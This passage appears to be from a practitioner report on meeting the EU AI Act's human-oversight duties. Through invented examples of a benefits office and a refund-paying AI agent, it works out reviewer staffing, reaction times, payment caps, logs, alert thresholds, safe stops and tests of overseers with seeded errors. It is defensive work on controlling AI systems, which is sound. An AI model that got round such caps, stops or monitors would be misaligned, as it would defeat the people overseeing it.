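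None of these three headings mentions approving an output before it takes effect, as the benefits office does. The closest is a heading on technically preventing unreviewed identification outputs, in the clause on remote biometric identification. This fits the reading that Article 14 is mostly about people on the loop.

Other headings cover measures that the deployer carries out, including limits on residual risk (the risk that remains after other controls). Separate headings cover testing for automation bias, tools that help people interpret outputs, and functions that let a person disregard, override or reverse an output or bring the system to a safe state. A final clause covers the instructions for use and the technical documentation. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British edition, is primarily for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into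 service, according to its scope statement. The software company is therefore a more likely reader than the benefits office, which will have to calculate its own minutes per refusal.

### How many officials the benefits office needs

Suppose a careful review of one refusal takes an official 12 minutes: two to read the system's reason, six to compare it with the claimant's documents, two to check the benefit rule and two to record her decision. All figures for this office are invented. Reviewing the 240 proposed refusals then takes 48 hours every day. An official working an eight-hour day may have six hours left for reviewing after breaks, meetings and telephone calls, so the office needs eight officials.

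With only two officials, the office has 12 hours of review a day, or 3 minutes for each refusal. In that time, an official can read the system's reason and start on the documents, but she can't finish comparing them. In practice, she would only be checking that the system had given a reason.

Eight officials are enough only if the day is average and nobody is ill. If one is away, the other seven can review 210 refusals, and 30 have to wait. On a day with 300 proposed refusals, the office would need ten officials. A backlog doesn't let wrong refusals through, because none takes effect without approval, but one or two of the 30 people waiting should be receiving money and may be running out of it. The office therefore needs a rule for who calls in more reviewers when there is a backlog, and how soon. Without one, the officials will probably read faster to clear it.

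The office would be unwise to guess the 12 minutes. It could give experienced officials old refusals that appeals have since settled, withhold the outcomes, and time how long they need to reach the right answer. Some would take four minutes, for instance where a signature is missing, and others half an hour. Because the 12 minutes is an average, officials can spend less time on simple refusals and more on difficult ones.

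A separate minimum time for each case is useful. If the office required at least four minutes for every refusal, refusals would take at least 16 hours a day. Two officials have only 12 hours between them, so a manager who tried to run the office with two would break a written rule.

The obvious objection is that the office would spend 48 staff hours a day to find at most 12 wrong refusals, or at least four hours for each. Sampling or automatic filters could reduce the hours, but some refusals would then go out unread. Somebody has to decide whether four hours of an official's time is too much to spend on protecting one person's income. The calculation makes that choice clear to the manager, whereas it was hidden when she divided the hours she had by the number of refusals.

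### How fast a person can stop the refund agent

A person can review a refusal the next day, though the delay does the claimant some harm. Other systems act too quickly for review to wait that long. For example, an online shop might use an AI agent to issue refunds. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools, and this one can make payments. The shop and its figures are also invented. A refund agent would probably fall outside the Act's high-risk categories, but the calculation is the same for systems inside them.

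In this example, the agent starts paying refunds that nobody is owed, at €1,000 a minute. The key measure is the reaction time, which runs from the first sign of a fault to the moment an intervention takes effect. We assume the first wrong refund is also the first sign.

| Step (invented figures) | Minutes | Paid out by the end of the step |
|---|---|---|
| The monitoring software raises an alert | 2 | €2,000 |
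| The supervisor notices it | 5 | €7,000 |
| She decides to stop the agent | 3 | €10,000 |
| The stop takes effect | 1 | €11,000 |

The loss is the rate of payment multiplied by the reaction time, so the shop loses €11,000 before the supervisor stops the agent. If the shop's owner has set a limit of €2,000 per fault, the supervisor can't keep the loss within it, because the alert alone takes two minutes and the shop reaches the limit before she could know that anything is wrong.

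The shop might have her watch the payments continuously instead. This removes the time the alert takes and, if her attention never wanders, the time she takes to notice it. She still needs three minutes to decide, and the stop takes another minute to work, so the delay costs €4,000. Training might shorten the decision, but she would have to decide within one minute every time, after hours in which nothing happened.

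The five minutes for noticing the alert is the least reliable figure in the table because it assumes that someone is on duty. If the fault starts at night and the supervisor sees the alert eight hours later, the agent will already have paid out €480,000. This problem is more dangerous in insulin systems, where the overseer is usually the patient and the system often works while she sleeps. In Gaube and colleagues' insulin case, the alarms grow louder and the device vibrates. Some alerts also predict dangerously low or high blood sugar, which gives her more time.

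The shop can also gain time by holding each refund for 15 minutes before the money leaves. An alert on the waiting refunds would let the supervisor cancel all the bad ones with four minutes to spare, and few customers would mind the delay. But the hold works only while someone is on duty, because at night the money would still leave after 15 minutes and be just as hard to recover.

To keep the loss under €2,000 at any hour, the shop needs an automatic cap. A simple one would let the agent pay out no more than €2,000 in any 12-minute period, and would lock the agent at that limit until a person unlocks it. At €1,000 a minute, the agent reaches the cap within two minutes. Without the lock, it could pay out another €2,000 every 12 minutes, or €10,000 an hour.

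The 12-minute period is deliberately longer than the supervisor's 11-minute reaction time. Suppose a slower fault costs €150 a minute. It never triggers the cap, because it costs only €1,800 in 12 minutes, but a supervisor on duty stops it after 11 minutes, when it has cost €1,650. At any rate of loss, everything the agent pays out between the first sign of a fault and her stop falls within a single 12-minute period, so the cap limits the total to €2,000. If she became slower and needed 20 minutes, some faults could cost more than €2,000 before she stopped them, without ever triggering the cap. The shop would then have to lengthen the period or find out why she had slowed down.

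A slow fault that starts when nobody is on duty, or that never raises an alert, can continue below the cap. At €150 a minute, it would cost €216,000 in a day. A daily limit would reduce that loss, and so would a retrospective review in which someone compares each morning's list of refunds with the goods customers returned. The cap will also sometimes stop honest refunds. If the agent normally pays out €100 a minute, 12 ordinary minutes come to €1,200, which is below the cap, but refunds might reach it during a busy hour after a holiday. The shop may then want to raise the cap, and the owner would have to accept a larger loss.

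The company that built the agent can measure how long the alert and the stop take, but only the shop knows how soon its supervisor notices an alert and decides what to do. Neither can calculate the 11 minutes alone, so one has to ask the other for its figures before the agent goes live.

### A requirement for each system

With the harm, the people and the numbers settled, the benefits office could write its requirement like this, using the invented figures:

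The harm is that a person entitled to benefit loses their income because of a wrong refusal. The sign of this is that the claimant's documents or the benefit rules contradict the system's reason for refusing, so the screen shows the reason and the relevant documents side by side. An official whom the office has trained and assigned to review refusals acts as the overseer. For every 30 proposed refusals, the office rosters one such official with six hours for reviewing. She approves the refusal, rejects it or asks the claimant for more evidence, and she needs nobody's permission to reject it. She spends at least four minutes on each refusal and records her decision before the refusal takes effect and within two working days of the proposal. If any refusal has waited for more than one working day, the manager brings in another trained reviewer that day.

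An auditor could check most of this in an afternoon. She would try to send out an unreviewed refusal in a test copy of the system and confirm that the system blocks it. She would then take a month of records, look for refusals that took effect before an official recorded a decision, count the reviews shorter than four minutes, and divide each day's proposed refusals by the number of officials on duty. Any figure above 30 is a breach, regardless of budget. These checks would show that the officials had the time, documents and authority to find wrong refusals. To learn whether they do find them, she would have to give them some refusals she knows are wrong.

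The shop's requirement gives less of the work to a person:

The harm is that the agent pays refunds nobody is owed, and the owner accepts a loss of at most €2,000 from one fault while a supervisor is on duty. The signs are refunds that match no returned goods, or refunds that reach €2,000 in any 12 minutes. The supervisor on duty oversees the agent. When nobody is on duty, the €2,000 cap still applies, along with a daily limit of €10,000. The payment software blocks all refunds at either limit, before the payment that would exceed it, and the agent cannot change the limits. The supervisor may also stop the agent at any time, and when she is on duty, her stop must take effect within 11 minutes of the first wrong refund. Only she may unlock the agent, after reading the refunds from the last 12 minutes.

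The daily limit of €10,000 is also an invented figure. It applies only while nobody is on duty, because the agent's ordinary refunds would exceed it over a full day. Under this limit, a slow fault at night could cost five times what the owner accepts by day. She might refuse that and switch the agent off when the supervisor goes home.

To test the requirement, the shop would connect a copy of the agent to a payment system with no real money in it. A tester would make the copy issue false refunds at €1,000 a minute and check that it paid out no more than €2,000 before the block. The tester would then run the slower fault, at €150 a minute, during an ordinary shift without warning the supervisor, and time how long the supervisor took to stop it. If the supervisor took 14 minutes, she would have missed the deadline, and the shop would have lost €2,100 in a real incident.

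## Building the records, alerts, overrides and stops

The benefits office now requires a recorded decision for every refusal, and the shop requires the supervisor's stop to take effect within 11 minutes of the first wrong refund. The alert and her response take 10 of those minutes, which leaves one for the stop. Engineers still have to build these functions, and a function can look finished on the screen but not work properly. For example, a log may omit a fact an investigator needs, or a stop may leave a payment half made.

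### What a log has to hold

Suppose a claimant wins her appeal eight months after a refusal, and the office wants to know why its official approved the refusal. The official has forgotten the case, so somebody has to reconstruct the decision from the log.

| What the log holds | Invented entry | Why the investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Times | Proposed 09:14, opened 10:38, approved 10:42, letter sent 17:00 | To see how long the official had the file open, and whether she could still have stopped the letter |
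| Model version and settings | Version 4.2, refuses at 0.80 or above | An update may have changed the system since then |
| Input | A fixed copy of the claim as the system received it | The claimant may have sent more documents later |
| Output | "Refuse", score 0.83, "income above limit" | This is what the official had to judge |
| What the overseer saw | Reason and page 1 of the payslip; page 2 not opened | Page 2 may have contradicted the reason |
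| What she could do | "Reject" working, no second signature needed | An approval means little if she had no alternative |
| Action | Official 17 approved, no comment | To compare her decision with the system's proposal |

Designers most easily forget the rows on what the overseer saw and could do. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion thread on an EU forum, Phiri (2026) imagined a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation, and asked whether the clinician's organisation could show six months later what had been on her screen and whether she could have intervened. One participant, Royce Priem, replied that these two facts exist only at the moment of decision and are lost unless something captures them then. These are practitioners' opinions, and Phiri also promotes a framework for such records, but Priem's point seems right, since the office can look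 up the model version later but not which page was open.

AESIA recommends recording both the action the system proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally took. The office can then calculate how often its officials disagree with the system. It would still need the other rows to find out why they agreed with a particular wrong refusal.

Two draft standards go into more detail. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging, describes a log entry as a timestamp, a source, an event type code, the data and a severity level. It gives a user override as an example of an event type, and its three triggers for logging are ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. According to the summary in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the information to log includes error codes, failed operations, retries, escalation and recovery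 steps. These records would help an engineer investigate a crash, but a wrong refusal usually produces no error code because the software ran as its developers built it.

The European draft prEN 18229-1, which belongs to the same series as DIN's draft on oversight, defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not happen. The shop could therefore log an unacknowledged alert as an event. Under the draft, how long an organisation keeps its logs also depends on the harm. If the harm is irreversible, the organisation must keep them until people can identify and attribute the harm. The Act's six-month minimum would be too short for the claimant who won after eight months. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) noted in June that neither standard was final.

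Logging everything would be a mistake. ISO/IEC warns that logging adds complexity and cost and can slow the AI system down. A log of every page an official opens also reveals her working habits, and she may start opening pages just so the log shows she did. The office could allow only people investigating a particular case or auditing a sample to see these logs, and tell its officials about this restriction.

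To test the log, the office could have an observer sit beside an official for 20 test cases and note what the official sees and does. A colleague who wasn't there would then reconstruct each decision from the log alone, and the office would compare the two accounts. This would expose some common failures. The log may hold a link to the claimant's file rather than a copy, so it now leads to a different file. Two computers' clocks may disagree, so the letter seems to leave before the approval. Or the log may have filled up one afternoon while the system kept running without recording anything. The ISO/IEC draft requires the technical documentation to specify how the system handles such failures.

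### A log that cannot support a finding

Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a log can satisfy the letter of the Act's recording duty and still not be enough to show that oversight was possible. The argument concerns yes-or-no findings about particular events, such as whether a human could have intervened. A record is enough to settle such a question only if some procedure could work out the right answer from its contents.

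Suppose the benefits office's log contains only the line "10:42, refusal approved, official 17, action permitted". The "reject" button may have worked, with the letter not due to leave until 17:00, or an update may have disabled the button that morning. The official could have intervened only in the first case, but the log line would be the same in both, so it cannot show whether intervention was possible. Making the log tamper-evident would not fix this, because it would prove only that nobody had changed the line.

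Janssen concludes that the record needs two additions. The first is typing, which means labelling events with their legally relevant categories. For example, labels might show that official 17 was the assigned overseer and that her click was a decision about a person's benefit. The second is the relation needed to answer an investigator's question. To find out whether she could intervene, the investigator must be able to connect the click to the authority she held at 10:42 and to the time left before the refusal took effect.

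The argument is valid but close to true by definition, since Janssen assumes a bare log that lacks the information in question. Finding out how many real logs are that bare requires evidence. Janssen concedes that the criterion may be trivial if deployed systems already record enough, and plans an experiment with three panels of experts. One panel would get the plain action log, another would get the log and a graph of what derived from what, and the last would get records with both labels and relations. If the first panel did as well as the last on questions about relations, the criterion would be false or trivial for that setting. Janssen has published the protocol but no results.

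The European draft gives some reason to take the argument seriously, because it defines traceability, for the purposes of the Act's logging article, as the ability to reconstruct how the AI system was functioning. A provider could meet that definition with a log that contains nothing about the overseer's situation. The exception is remote biometric identification, where the logs must identify the people who verified a match.

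Janssen allows the extra information to be kept in any functionally equivalent form, so the office could combine the log with its history of staff permissions and software updates, as long as their clocks are synchronized. Even a complete record only makes a finding possible, because somebody may have entered false information, or the official may have had every power to intervene and used it badly.

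### Where to set an alert

An alert is a signal that an overseer should look at something now. Its specification has to cover the sign being monitored, the threshold that triggers the alert, the person who receives it and what happens if that person doesn't respond. The threshold is the hardest to choose because lowering it catches more faults but also causes more false alarms.

Suppose the shop's agent pays 1,200 refunds in an eight-hour shift, averaging €40 each, and 12 of them are wrong. Monitoring software gives each refund a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and the supervisor needs two minutes to check an alert.

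| Invented figures: alert at a score of | Wrong refunds caught | Wrong refunds missed | False alarms | Time to check all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11 | 1 | 238 | 8 h 18 min |
| 60 | 9 | 3 | 59 | 2 h 16 min |
| 90 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 22 min |

At a threshold of 30, checking the alerts takes longer than the shift, so the supervisor would have to skip some or skim them all. The software wrongly flags just one correct refund in five, but there are 99 times as many correct refunds as wrong ones, so only 11 of the 249 alerts are real. A threshold that worked well in a trial with equal numbers of correct and wrong refunds could therefore be useless in the shop.

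The shop can choose a threshold by comparing costs. If the supervisor's time costs €30 an hour, each alert costs €1. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 60 catches four more wrong refunds, worth €160 in total, and adds €57 in alerts. Lowering it again to 30 saves only €80 more and adds €181 in alerts. So 60 is the best of the three, assuming the supervisor can cancel a bad refund in time. If each missed fault cost more than about €90, 30 would be better, but the shop would need a second supervisor. When the loss is somebody's income or health, a price per fault is much harder to defend, but any choice of threshold still implies one.

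The same trade-off affects alerts on totals. The benefits office's analyst investigates any week in which officials overturn more than 85 refusals; the usual number is 60. A fault that raised the weekly average to 80 would trigger her rule in only about one week in four. A threshold of 70 would catch it in about six weeks out of seven, but she would also investigate about one ordinary week in eleven.

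Reducing false alarms can also slow the response. The shop could have the software wait for several suspicious refunds close together before raising an alert, but in the fault that cost €1,000 a minute, each extra minute of waiting would cost another €1,000 until the cap blocked the agent.

The shop can test the detector by replaying old refunds whose outcomes it knows and counting the catches and false alarms. It should also test the whole route to the supervisor, since an accurate alert fails if it goes to the inbox of someone who has left. If she doesn't acknowledge an alert within two minutes, for example, the software could call a second person. An alert can also fail less visibly if it relies on the same data as the agent. If the agent pays a false refund because the returns database wrongly lists the goods as returned, monitoring software that checks the same database will find nothing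 suspicious. A tester could catch this by corrupting a test copy of the database. The shop would then need an independent source, such as the warehouse's count of returned parcels.

### Disregarding, overriding and reversing

The Act requires that overseers be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. DIN's draft on oversight gives each function its own heading. Separating them is useful because a system can provide one but lack another. DIN set 7 October 2026 as the deadline for public comments, so the headings may still change.

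Disregarding an output means deciding as if the system had proposed nothing, so officials must be able to do the work without the output. To check this, a tester can hide the system's verdict and ask an official to finish the case. The tester may find that the official can't close the form while the field for the system's score is empty, or that an undecided case is automatically refused at midnight.

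Overriding an output means replacing it with a different one that takes effect. When the official changes "refuse" to "pay", every later step has to follow her decision. The tester should override a refusal in a test copy and follow the claim until the money and the letter go out, because a correct message on the screen is weak evidence that the later steps will follow the override. A nightly program might copy the system's original output back over her decision, and the claimant would then get a refusal that the official had rejected.

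Reversing an output means undoing the effects it has already had. This is usually the hardest of the three because effects spread. If the office wrongly refuses a claim and tells the housing department, the department may stop the claimant's rent support, and correcting the benefit record won't restore it. The specification should list every place an output goes, who corrects each one and how soon. To test reversal, the office could send a refusal through test copies of all the listed systems, reverse it and check whether any effects remain. If the list omits a system, the test can pass while a real claimant still loses her rent support, so the office should also check the list against the messages its systems actually send.

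Some effects cannot be reversed, such as a night spent on the street. A specification that includes a procedure to "reverse" a refusal should state this limit. Otherwise, the office may check less before refusing because it can pay arrears later.

### Why a stop button is not enough

Records, alerts and overrides deal with single outputs, whereas a stop interrupts a whole system in the middle of its work. Stopping it may cause more harm than the fault itself.

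A stop button that only cuts off an insulin pump's delivery can replace one danger with another. A person with type 1 diabetes makes little or no insulin, and a pump usually gives her a fast-acting kind that wears off within hours. If a faulty program is giving her too much, her blood sugar may fall dangerously low, and stopping delivery is the right response. But if she remains without insulin, her blood sugar rises and acids can build up in her blood, which can kill her.

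A safe state for the pump depends on the fault and on the patient. If the program is unreliable but her blood sugar is normal, the pump could bypass the program and deliver a steady background dose that her doctor set in advance. If her blood sugar is already low, it could pause delivery, sound an alarm and indicate when she must act. The design would also have to allow for a failed sensor, which would leave the pump without a reliable blood sugar reading. It needs a rule for each case and a backup that works without the pump, such as an injection pen. A tester would run every combination of fault and blood sugar level on a simulated patient and follow her for many hours, since a test that ended when delivery stopped would miss any harm that developed afterward.

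Payments can be unsafe to interrupt for a different reason. Suppose the refund agent marks an order as refunded and then tells the bank to pay. If the supervisor stops the agent between the two steps, the shop's records show a refund that the customer never receives. Reversing the steps could instead result in a double payment. If the agent is stopped after the bank pays but before it marks the order, it finds the order unmarked after the restart and pays the refund again.

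Engineers can deal with this by giving every refund a unique number before the first step, so that the bank can reject a second payment with the same number. When the supervisor stops the agent, the software accepts no new refunds, finishes or cancels those in progress, and compares the shop's records with the bank's. It then gives the supervisor a list of any refunds that don't match. This takes longer than cutting the power, but it must finish within the one minute that remains after the supervisor decides to stop the agent.

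The stop must also cover refunds that the agent has issued but the shop is still holding. If the shop holds each refund for 15 minutes, the timer may keep releasing money after the agent has stopped. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2017), a standard on preventing machines from starting unexpectedly, addresses a similar problem. It covers energy stored in compressed springs or raised parts as well as the power supply. A spring can still injure a mechanic who has switched off the electricity. The refund agent might also restart unexpectedly if a scheduled program launches it each morning. To test for these problems, the shop would stop a test copy at every step of a refund, leave it overnight, restart it and check that the bank has paid each customer at most once.

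Whether a stop is safe also depends on the surroundings. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Chambers (2025) recalled learning from road engineers that shutting down a freeway is itself dangerous. Drivers expect the vehicles ahead to keep moving, so they are slow to react to ones that have stopped.

AESIA recommends that a system have a way to deactivate it immediately and a continuity plan for restoring the process it supports. If the benefits office switched off its screening system, a backlog would build up, because 1,200 claims would still arrive every day. If each took 12 minutes to handle by hand (an invented figure), a day's claims would take 240 hours, or 40 officials working six hours each, and the office has only eight. Unless its plan puts the most urgent claims first and brings in staff from elsewhere,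 the manager will be very reluctant to switch the system off, even when she should.

Stops vary in how well they work, so a specification that only requires one to exist leaves out most of what matters. StandICT.eu, an online catalogue of standards, lists a published standard with procedures for measuring and testing an autonomous system's ability to fail safely, on a scale from weak to strong. A graded result like this is more informative than a record that a stop button exists.

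### When nobody can undo the action

If an action is irreversible, overseers have to intervene before it takes effect. Designers can add a delay, release the system in stages or require approval.

A delay before an irreversible action leaves time to cancel it. It helps only if a person or system checks the decision during the delay and has enough time to react. The claimant can do this check herself. If she is renewing a benefit and the office keeps paying her for, say, 14 days after sending the refusal letter, she can point out the misread payslip before she loses any income. For a new claimant, the same delay only postpones her first payment, so the office would have to protect her in another way.

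With staged release, a new version of the system handles a small share of cases before it gets the rest. This limits how many people a faulty update affects, though it doesn't protect the first ones. Suppose an update doubles the wrong refusals from 12 a day to 24. If the office releases it for every claim and the analyst notices after five working days, the update has added 60 wrong refusals. If it handles only a tenth of the claims, it adds about six in the same time.

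However, a small stage also provides less evidence. On a tenth of the claims, the office would expect about one wrong refusal a day from the old version and two from the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After ten working days, the totals would be around 12 and 24, and the analyst could usually tell the versions apart. By then, the update would have added 12 wrong refusals instead of 60. An office that moved to full release after two quiet days would get little of this protection, so the plan should specify the number of cases each stage needs as well as the share it covers.

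Approval beforehand protects each person the most, as long as the approver really checks, but it also takes the most staff time. AESIA usually recommends it for high-risk systems. It does not particularly recommend "human on the loop", its term for review after a fully automated action, because the effects on people's rights may be hard to reverse. Baum and Laux define the term more broadly, to include a person who can block an action before it happens. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that ambiguous use of words such as "oversight" and "control" could undermine efforts to design and evaluate supervised systems. Ambiguous use of "on the loop" could do the same. An engineer who read AESIA's advice with Baum and Laux's definition in mind might reject a 15-minute hold with a cancel button, even though AESIA's concern about hard-to-reverse effects hardly applies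 to it.

Approval also has to suit the speed of the system. In AESIA's insulin example, the system proposes the next dose, a doctor validates or adjusts it, and the patient fills the pump. This could work for a few doses a day, but a pump that adjusted delivery every five minutes would need 288 approvals a day for each patient. AESIA acknowledges that approving every action is often impossible at high volume, but its example uses a pump slow enough to avoid the problem. For a faster pump, the doctor could instead approve the limits within which it may act and review the results later.

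### Which items of the guide and the mapping can be tested

AESIA's guide and an academic mapping, both from December 2025, try to turn Article 14 into requirements that someone can check. The mapping, *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025), sorts the Act's duties for high-risk systems into eleven groups and lists verification methods for each. It labels each method either a test, which is an empirical evaluation of how the system behaves, or a control, which is a process-based safeguard such as documentation or a governance structure.

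| Source | Item | Can somebody test it as written? |
|---|---|---|
| AESIA | Log the system's action and the person's | Yes, by making known decisions and reading the log |
| AESIA | A mode that produces deliberate errors, in test environments only | Yes for the function, including an attempt to switch it on in live use; the guide sets no pass mark for the people |
| AESIA | Immediate deactivation | Only after somebody replaces "immediate" with a time and describes the safe state |
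| AESIA | An interface for overseeing the system | Hardly; this mostly repeats Article 14 |
| Buscemi and colleagues | An operator can take control at any time | Yes, once somebody sets a time limit |
| Buscemi and colleagues | Operators can supervise and intervene when necessary | No; this restates the principle |
| Buscemi and colleagues | The organisation has defined and documented its oversight | Only that the documents exist |
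| Buscemi and colleagues | Tamper-evident logs | Yes, by trying to alter an entry; but the log may still omit what the overseer saw |

The other three oversight methods in the mapping concern users' consent, their preferences and their ability to switch AI functions on or off. A tester could easily check all three, but they protect the choices of the person using the system and wouldn't help an official catch a wrong refusal.

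Buscemi and colleagues label all seven of their oversight methods as controls rather than tests. In their robustness group, five of the seven methods are tests, including one in which engineers inject faults into a production-like environment. The other two are backup components and a mechanism for handing over to a human when the system fails. The labels may be partly a matter of convenience, since an assessor could confirm that a manual override works by trying it. Buscemi and colleagues also describe controls and tests as complementary and don't claim that their mapping is exhaustive. Still, an assessor who followed the labels would inject faults to test the software but check human oversight mainly by reading about it. Fault injection would suit oversight well too, because it is how the shop would discover a half-completed payment.

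The Spanish guide has a similar weakness. It ends with a list of 32 manuals and other technical documents, the last of which is a description of the mechanism or procedure for interrupting the system. A provider could supply all 32 without anyone having tried to interrupt the system. The list serves the Act's separate duty to keep technical documentation, and AESIA does recommend acceptance tests elsewhere. But the guide repeats the Act's phrase "safe state" without defining it, so a tester who did interrupt the system would have no standard for judging the result.

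Most weak items need only a few additions to become testable. For the refund agent, "operators can intervene when necessary" could become: "A tester stops a copy of the agent at each step of a refund. Within one minute of each stop, no more money leaves, even for refunds on hold. The software lists every refund where the shop's records differ from the bank's. After a restart, the bank pays no refund twice." The provider could run this test before selling the agent, and the shop could repeat it after connecting the agent to its bank.

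## Testing whether overseers catch the errors

An engineer can test the refund agent by stopping a copy of it at every step of a payment and checking where the money ends up. The benefits official is harder to test because she has to use her judgement, which may vary over the week. The office already gives her the time, documents and authority to reject wrong refusals, but it still has to test whether she rejects them.

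### Checklists and experiments

In their paper on compliance testing, Langer and colleagues expect tests of oversight to fall somewhere between a checklist and an experiment. An auditor with a checklist would confirm, for example, that somebody has told the overseer about her tendency to overtrust AI outputs, that she has had adequate training, and that there is a stop button. In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs, stepped in when they should, and overrode the outputs that needed overriding. Researchers could also compare designs, such as different ways of explaining an output, to see which helps overseers most.

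The checklist might take an afternoon, but the official could pass all three items and still approve every wrong refusal. An experiment would reveal this, but Langer and colleagues point out that it requires people with a background in psychology or human-computer interaction, that its results may not carry over to another setting, and that reliable conclusions often take several studies. The office would also have to decide when to repeat the experiment, for instance after an update.

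They suggest adding an experiment when the checklist doesn't give a clear enough result, but a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. A better reason to start with the checklist is that the office learns more from a failure than from a pass. If the "reject" button is broken, the office knows without an experiment that the oversight doesn't work, whereas a working button shows only that an experiment is worth running.

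### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of the system's proposals that officials overturn. It is not a reliable measure of oversight, because an official can overturn many proposals and still miss the system's errors. Managers may treat it as one because an official who never disagrees with the system appears to be approving proposals without checking them.

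Signal detection theory offers a way to test whether overseers catch errors. Psychologists use it to study tasks in which people look for something among distractions, such as a radar operator watching for aircraft on a noisy screen. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to overseers who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. The theory distinguishes between how well overseers can tell wrong outputs from correct ones and how readily they object.

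A test needs to measure both the overseer's hit rate, which is the share of wrong outputs she rejects, and her false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs she rejects. Suppose the office's officials have a hit rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 (all the office's figures are still invented). Of the 240 refusals the system proposes each day, 12 are wrong. On average, the officials overturn 7.2 of those 12 and 22.8 of the 228 correct ones. That makes 30 overturned refusals a day, an override rate of 12.5%, but only about a quarter of those 30 were wrong.

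The theory assumes that each refusal leaves the official with some degree of suspicion. Wrong refusals arouse more of it on average, but the two kinds overlap, because a correct refusal can look odd and a wrong one can look routine. She overturns a refusal when her suspicion passes a threshold. Her sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong refusals arouse and the average for correct ones, measured in standard deviations. If suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread in both cases, then

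d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Here z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.53. An official who can't tell wrong refusals from correct ones has a d′ of zero.

| Invented reviewers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong refusals caught, of 12 | Correct refusals overturned, of 228 | Override rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
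| Reluctant to object | 0.30 | 0.02 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.4% | 1.5 |
| The office's officials | 0.60 | 0.10 | 7.2 | 22.8 | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| Quick to object | 0.80 | 0.25 | 9.6 | 57 | 27.8% | 1.5 |
| Overturns at random | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.5 | 28.5 | 12.5% | 0 |

A reviewer who overturned one refusal in eight at random would have the same override rate as the officials, but would catch 1.5 wrong refusals a day instead of 7.2. A manager who saw only the override rate couldn't distinguish this reviewer from the officials. The manager might also conclude that the reluctant reviewer is less competent than the others, when that reviewer is as good as the officials at spotting wrong refusals but needs stronger signs of error before objecting.

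A high rate of agreement is just as hard to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. They may have been rubber-stamping, but careful review can produce the same rate. In the benefits example, 95% of the system's proposed refusals are correct, so a perfect official would accept 95% of them. Interpreting the VioGén figure requires knowing whether the officers disagreed in the right cases.

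Knowing both d′ and the threshold also helps the office choose a remedy. An official with a low d′ probably needs better information, more time or more training. If her d′ is high but she hardly ever objects, the office should look at what happens to people who object. Officials' suspicion may not follow the two bell curves that d′ assumes, so the office should always record the two rates alongside d′.

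Without these officials, the office sends out 12 wrong refusals each day. With them, it still sends out 4.8 and also pays 22.8 people who aren't entitled, for a total of 27.6 errors. Oversight therefore more than doubles the number of errors. Leaving aside staff time, it is worthwhile only if a wrong refusal does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a wrong payment. That seems likely when a refusal can make someone lose her home, but the case for oversight would be much less obvious for a system that recommends films.

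False alarms also weaken the office's other checks. Its analyst investigates any week with more than 85 overturned refusals, a threshold based on the assumption that officials overturn every wrong refusal and no correct ones. But these officials overturn about 150 refusals a week. If an update doubled the system's wrong refusals, the total would rise only to about 180, and a threshold of 175 would miss the increase in about one week in three.

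### How many errors a test needs

A hit rate from a handful of cases means little. If an official catches all of 20 known errors, she could still be someone who misses as many as 14% in the long run. The usual formula for the number of errors needed is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

where p is the expected hit rate, m is the acceptable margin, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a hit rate of 0.60 and a margin of 10 percentage points, n comes to 93. If the office repeated such a test many times, about 95% of its estimates would fall within 10 points of the true rate. A margin of 5 points would take 369 errors.

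The team receives 12 wrong refusals a day, so it reaches 93 in eight working days. One official who handles 30 cases a day receives 1.5 and needs 62 working days, or about three months, to reach 93. Testing only the team is faster but can hide a weak official. If seven officials have a hit rate of 0.66 and the eighth has one of 0.20, the team still averages 0.60, but claimants whose files reach the eighth official have very little protection.

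Comparing two designs takes longer still. Suppose the office hopes a new screen will raise the hit rate from 0.60 to 0.70. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, it needs about 350 errors with each screen. If half the team uses each one, the trial lasts almost 60 working days. A hospital or bank with thousands of cases a day could finish sooner, but a small firm might never finish. This supports Langer and colleagues' suggestion that oversight requirements may have to draw on pooled results from many studies.

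The team sees 93 wrong refusals in eight days, but nobody can tell which they are without establishing the right answer for all 1,920 refusals from those days. Rechecking a sample of approved refusals doesn't help much, because only 4.8 of the 210 that officials approve each day are wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain about two errors. Appeals reveal some of the other errors, but only months later.

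### Seeded errors

The office can avoid this problem by planting errors of its own. A seeded error is a known wrong output placed among real outputs to test whether overseers catch it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the technology unit of the European Data Protection Supervisor, recommends a version from airport security called Threat Image Projection. The software adds fictional threat items to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable intervals. The screener responds as she would to a real threat and learns at once whether she caught or missed the fictional one.

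Old refusals that claimants overturned on appeal are a good source of seeds for the benefits office. A tester would change the names, dates and amounts, put the case into an official's queue, and block any letter from going out if she approves it. After she decides, the screen would show that the case was a test and what was wrong with it, which would also serve as training. The EDPS cites research on process control in which people who had experienced system failures during training later showed less automation bias.

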